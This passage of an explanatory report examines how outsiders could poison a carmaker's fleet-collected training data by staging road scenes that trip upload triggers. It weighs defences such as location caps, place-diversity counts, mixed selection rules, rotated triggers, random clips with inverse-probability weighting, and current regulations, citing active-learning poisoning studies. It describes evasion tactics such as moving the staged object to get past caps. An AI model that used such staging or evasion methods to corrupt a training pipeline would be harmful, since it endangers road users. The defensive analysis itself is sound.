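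Miller and colleagues faced the same conflict in their active learning experiments. They wanted to keep selecting uncertain examples because this is a good way to discover unknown kinds of examples in the pool, but they admitted that doing so "plays into the hands of the attacker".

Staged clips are probably a tiny minority of unusual clips, so filtering them out can also discard many useful ones. If one unusual clip in a thousand is staged, and a filter catches 90% of staged clips but wrongly rejects 5% of the others, the maker loses about 55 useful clips for every staged one it removes. Another method in the NIST taxonomy excludes an example if training on it lowers the model's accuracy. That method would probably keep a staged clip of a real shopping trolley if the clip was labelled correctly.

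Makers can avoid part of this conflict by looking at where clips come from instead of what they show, or by limiting how much any one selection rule can contribute. Outlier filters, signed sensor data and gradual software releases would complement these changes. Nobody has tested any of them against staged scenes, so the figures for trolleys below are again invented.

### Caps on places, cars and periods

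A cap limits how many clips the maker accepts from one place, one car or one period. In the trolley example, a limit of one clip per place per day cut 3,600 staged clips to 20. But if the limit resets every day, an outsider can still accumulate clips by leaving a harmless object in place for months.

A stricter maker could accept only m clips of a category from each place for as long as it keeps the dataset. If the category has n natural clips, an outsider who wants a share s of it then needs

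L = sn / ((1 − s)m)

different places. With 4,000 natural clips and a cap of five, a 10% share takes 89 places. With a cap of one, it takes 445. Without any cap, a single pavement supplied 47%.

The cap also discards useful clips. Five recordings cannot show a dangerous junction by day and night, in rain and snow, and in light and heavy traffic. At the Californian merge with so much hard braking, a maker would surely want more than five. The maker could set separate quotas for night or rain, but a trolley left out all winter would fill those too.

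As with the daily filter, an outsider can get around the cap by moving the object. To cap clips of an advertising van, the maker would have to recognise the van wherever it appeared, perhaps by its number plate. Doing so would be awkward for companies that promise to treat other road users only as objects in a traffic situation.

A cap of one clip per car would do little about strangers who each drive past a staged scene once, but it would stop an owner from adding more clips by driving past their own 40 times a day.

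A cap on a whole category can reduce the number of natural clips accepted. If the fleet uploads 20 natural trolley clips a day and the staged trolley adds 180, a maker that accepts only the first 50 trolley clips each day will get about 45 of the staged trolley and five natural ones, down from 20. The maker should therefore apply the location cap first, so that repeats from one pavement cannot use up the quota for every other street.

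### Requiring many independent places

Instead of capping each place, a maker could refuse to train on a new kind of scene until cars have recorded it in, say, ten unconnected places. It could also measure how widely a category is spread. If place j supplies a share q_j of the clips, the effective number of places is

K = 1 / Σⱼ q_j².

K equals the number of places when each place supplies the same number of clips. If the 4,000 natural trolley clips all come from different places, K is 4,000. Adding 3,600 clips from one pavement cuts K to about 4.5, a drop that would be hard to miss. If an outsider spread the same 3,600 clips evenly over 50 streets, K would be about 220. Clips in real categories are spread much less evenly, because shops that lose trolleys lose them repeatedly, so a maker would need to know the normal K for each category.

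Counting places rather than cars would give staged scenes less influence, since a hundred cars that photograph the same trolley only confirm that it is real, which was not in doubt. Karpathy's escalation rule for Tesla counts cars in one area, so repeated sightings there trigger more collection. A maker could require sightings in several areas before escalating, but it would then lose most of the extra views of the blocked motorway on-ramp in Karpathy's example, which exists in only one place.

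The main drawback is delay. If a rare scene turns up in a new place once a month, a ten-place requirement keeps it out of training for most of a year. Some things will never qualify, such as a tram design that runs in only two cities. A maker could let engineers review such clips and approve exceptions by hand.

### Mixing selection scores

A staged scene that scores highly on one selection measure may score poorly on another. Miller and colleagues tested this on the attack in which every poisoned example sits exactly on the classifier's boundary. They gave the learner a second rule, called maximum expected utility. For each unlabelled example, the learner retrains with each possible label in turn and estimates how well the updated classifier would do on all the data. It averages those estimates, weighted by how likely each label is, then requests a label for the example with the highest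 average.

At each step the learner used this second rule with probability q, and otherwise picked the example nearest the boundary. Under attack, accuracy improved as q rose from 25% to 75%, on the artificial data and on handwritten fives and sixes. Without an attack, changing q made little difference to accuracy.

Using only the second rule reduced errors fastest at first, but on the artificial data it kept picking examples from the same class. On both datasets it eventually settled on a worse boundary than the other rules could reach, with or without an attack. Mixing in some uncertain examples reduced the imbalance. Random selection also resisted the attack, but it ended up less accurate than the mixtures on the artificial data and did poorly on the digits without an attack.

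The test favoured the defence. The attacker deliberately added the boundary example with the lowest expected utility, which the second rule would pick last, and did not change tactics when the learner started mixing the rules. An attacker who knew about the mixture could look for examples that seemed both useful and uncertain, but nobody has designed an attack specifically for this mixture. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who broke 13 published defences against another kind of attack, and who recommend designing new attacks for each new defence instead of reusing familiar ones.

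The rule would also take too much computation for a carmaker to copy directly. With 190 unlabelled examples and two possible labels, the learner has to retrain about 380 times to make one choice. That is easy with a linear classifier but impractical with a driving model and a million clips. Dimlioglu and colleagues estimate usefulness with less computation by doing trial runs on groups of clips, but they did not test their method under attack.

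Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing randomly among selection rules, or combining several, so that an attacker cannot tune images to a fixed one. They leave this to future work and report no test of it. Their results show that how the rules are combined would matter. The entropy rule picked about 45 of the attacker's 50 images in its first batch of 100. If the collector had filled half of that batch at random, entropy would still have chosen the other 50 images, which could have included all 45 if they ranked near the top. Miller and colleagues also mixed rules, but their attacker added one example per round and so probably gained nothing in rounds that used the other rule.

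A collector can instead require each clip to score highly on several measures. This makes it harder for attackers to stage a scene that qualifies, but it also excludes more unstaged scenes. If a tenth of clips pass an uncertainty test, a tenth pass a novelty test and the two results are independent, only one clip in a hundred passes both.

Another option is to select images for variety. In *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021) sorted unlabelled images into clusters and picked the images in each cluster that were farthest from anything already labelled. They tested this on pictures of aeroplanes and frogs. Without an attack, their method needed an average of 572 labels to reach 89% accuracy, while random selection needed 1,186. With poisoned images in the pool, it was about as accurate as random selection and again needed about half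 as many labels.

This is weaker evidence of protection than it seems. The poison was meant to make the classifier misclassify one chosen picture without lowering its overall accuracy, so good overall accuracy does not show that the attack failed. Lin and colleagues also added artificial images to the training data, so it is hard to tell how much the selection rule contributed.

Such a rule appeals to a fleet because it makes copies less valuable, as a continually updated novelty score does. Unlike a location cap, it would work even if the maker had deleted all location data. An outsider could respond by changing the object and its background so that each version looked new.

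### Hiding and rotating the upload triggers

Keeping the selection details secret helps most against attacks that depend on exact scores, such as the attack by Zhi and colleagues, which failed without access to the collector's own model. Hiding a threshold makes little difference against someone who stages a scene with a real object, such as a trolley.

Rotation means switching upload triggers on and off, preferably at random times. It makes staging less predictable but does not reduce the average influence of staged scenes. If a maker has always run its trolley rule one week in four, it collects on average a quarter of the staged clips and a quarter of the natural ones, so the staged share stays at about 47%.

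An upload rule that is on for only a quarter of days would still frustrate some outsiders. Someone who can stage a scene for only one day has a 75% chance of choosing a day when the rule is off, and will never find out. But someone who can leave a trolley on a pavement all summer can expect the rule to be on for some of that time. The maker also misses three-quarters of the natural scenes, which is a serious loss if they are rare.

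A secret test set may be more useful than a secret trigger. Lin and colleagues propose keeping some labelled examples secret from attackers. If the retrained model's performance on these examples fell by more than a set amount, several people would independently check the newest batch. This could catch a staged scene that made the model hesitate on ordinary streets, but not one that affected only its response to a particular poster.

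### Random clips and inverse-probability weights

A maker can also reserve some of its uploads for clips chosen at random. Most will show uneventful driving, which upload triggers are supposed to avoid, but they let the maker measure how much its other clips differ from ordinary traffic and correct for the difference.

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. If a car keeps a clip with probability p, the clip gets the weight 1/p in training. A clip with a one-in-ten chance of being kept counts ten times, because it represents itself and nine similar clips that the car discarded.

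The earlier example of a one-in-a-million scene shows the effect. Cars upload every instance of it and one in ten thousand of all other clips. From 10 billion clips' worth of driving, the maker receives 10,000 clips of the scene and about a million others. If someone stages the scene until it is ten times as common, the maker receives 100,000 clips of it. Each has a weight of 1, and each of the other clips has a weight of 10,000. After staging, the scene's share of training is

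100,000 × 1 / (100,000 × 1 + 1,000,000 × 10,000) ≈ 0.001%,

which is exactly how common the scene now is on the road. The weights have removed the amplification that came from the upload trigger. They have not removed the tenfold increase, because the staged scenes really happened in front of the cars.

| | No weights | Weights of 1/√p | Weights of 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training before staging | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
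| Share of training after staging | 9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

However, the weights also defeat the trigger's purpose. Even without staging, the 10,000 clips of the rare scene together count for only as much as one random clip of ordinary driving. The model will hardly learn from them, although the maker has paid to store, send and label them. Weights of 1/√p are a compromise. They leave the scene with about 100 times its natural share, instead of 10,000 times, and the attacker gets the same reduced amplification.

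The full correction works only if every clip has some chance of selection. A trigger with a fixed threshold gives clips below it a probability of zero, and no weight can restore clips that the maker never received. This is another reason to reserve a random share. The maker should also correct only for the trigger's selection probabilities, not for those of a location cap. If a cap keeps one in 180 trolley clips each day, a weight of 180 makes the 20 surviving clips count as 3,600 again, which would undo the cap.

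The effect of weights can fade in long training, so a maker could instead include each clip with a probability proportional to its weight. This changes the mix of training examples directly.

Random clips can also be used to detect staging, without any weighting, because the scene's frequency in them rises tenfold after staging. The ratio of the scene's share of uploads to its share of the random clips stays close to 10,000, since the trigger amplifies natural and staged scenes equally. If uploads rise and the frequency in the random clips does not, the trigger is more likely to be firing on lookalikes.

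Detecting a change in how often a rare scene appears, however, requires a very large sample. A million random clips would contain about one instance before staging and ten afterwards. An alarm triggered by five or more instances would catch the change 97% of the time and go off falsely in about 0.4% of samples. With 100,000 random clips, the expected numbers are 0.1 and 1, which are too small to tell apart reliably.

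At random moments, a car could send a short report instead of a clip, giving only its location and the names of any rules that would have fired. Thousands of these reports would take up less space than one video of several megabytes. If they showed a sudden rise in trolleys, all on one street, the maker could look at the clips from that street before using them. A scene that somebody had been staging since before the reports began would look normal, because the reports would show no rise.

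### What the rules and standards cover

Carmakers already have to manage cyber security to sell cars in many countries. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines cyber security as protecting vehicles and their functions "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Its list of threats includes replacing a sensor, using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor, and faking messages to make it seem that many vehicles are on the road. It does not list staged scenes, poisoned training data or the manipulation of collection rules.

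Makers must assess "any other relevant risk" beyond those on the list, including risks from the car's interactions with external systems. An approval authority could therefore ask how a maker protects its upload triggers, but the regulation does not require it to. UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensors or transmissions, but this would not expose a staged trolley, because every source would correctly record it.

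The specification ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) deals more directly with AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in a vehicle's AI. A driving model that had learned something wrong from staged scenes could fall under this, but the stated scope does not mention deliberate manipulation. The specification also excludes the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle, which seems to leave out a program that selects clips on the maker's servers. Companies can still use it as a reference for such programs if they have no more specific guidance.

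The specification's requirements for datasets may help more than its scope. Abbaspour and colleagues list representativeness, independence and traceability among them. A dataset in which nearly half the trolleys stand on one pavement is not representative of trolleys. Traceability would give the maker the records it needs to notice this imbalance and apply caps. Abbaspour and colleagues also say that a dataset is not independent if all its data comes from the same city streets.

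The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to guard against data poisoning where appropriate. But it exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws from most of its direct requirements, including this one, and leaves the EU to write comparable requirements into vehicle legislation.

NIST's taxonomy comes closest to describing the attack. Vassilev and colleagues define "training data control" as the ability to insert or modify training examples, and they treat attackers who cannot choose the labels as a separate case. Someone who stages a scene has this control but cannot choose the labels. However, the section on poisoning has no category for attacks that exploit a selection rule, and the taxonomy is only voluntary guidance for companies.

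It does describe real attacks on systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, so that it would misclassify that family. In both cases the attackers used an ordinary public channel and relied on the operator to keep updating its model, as someone staging road scenes would. But they could produce new examples on a computer, without putting anything in front of a car.
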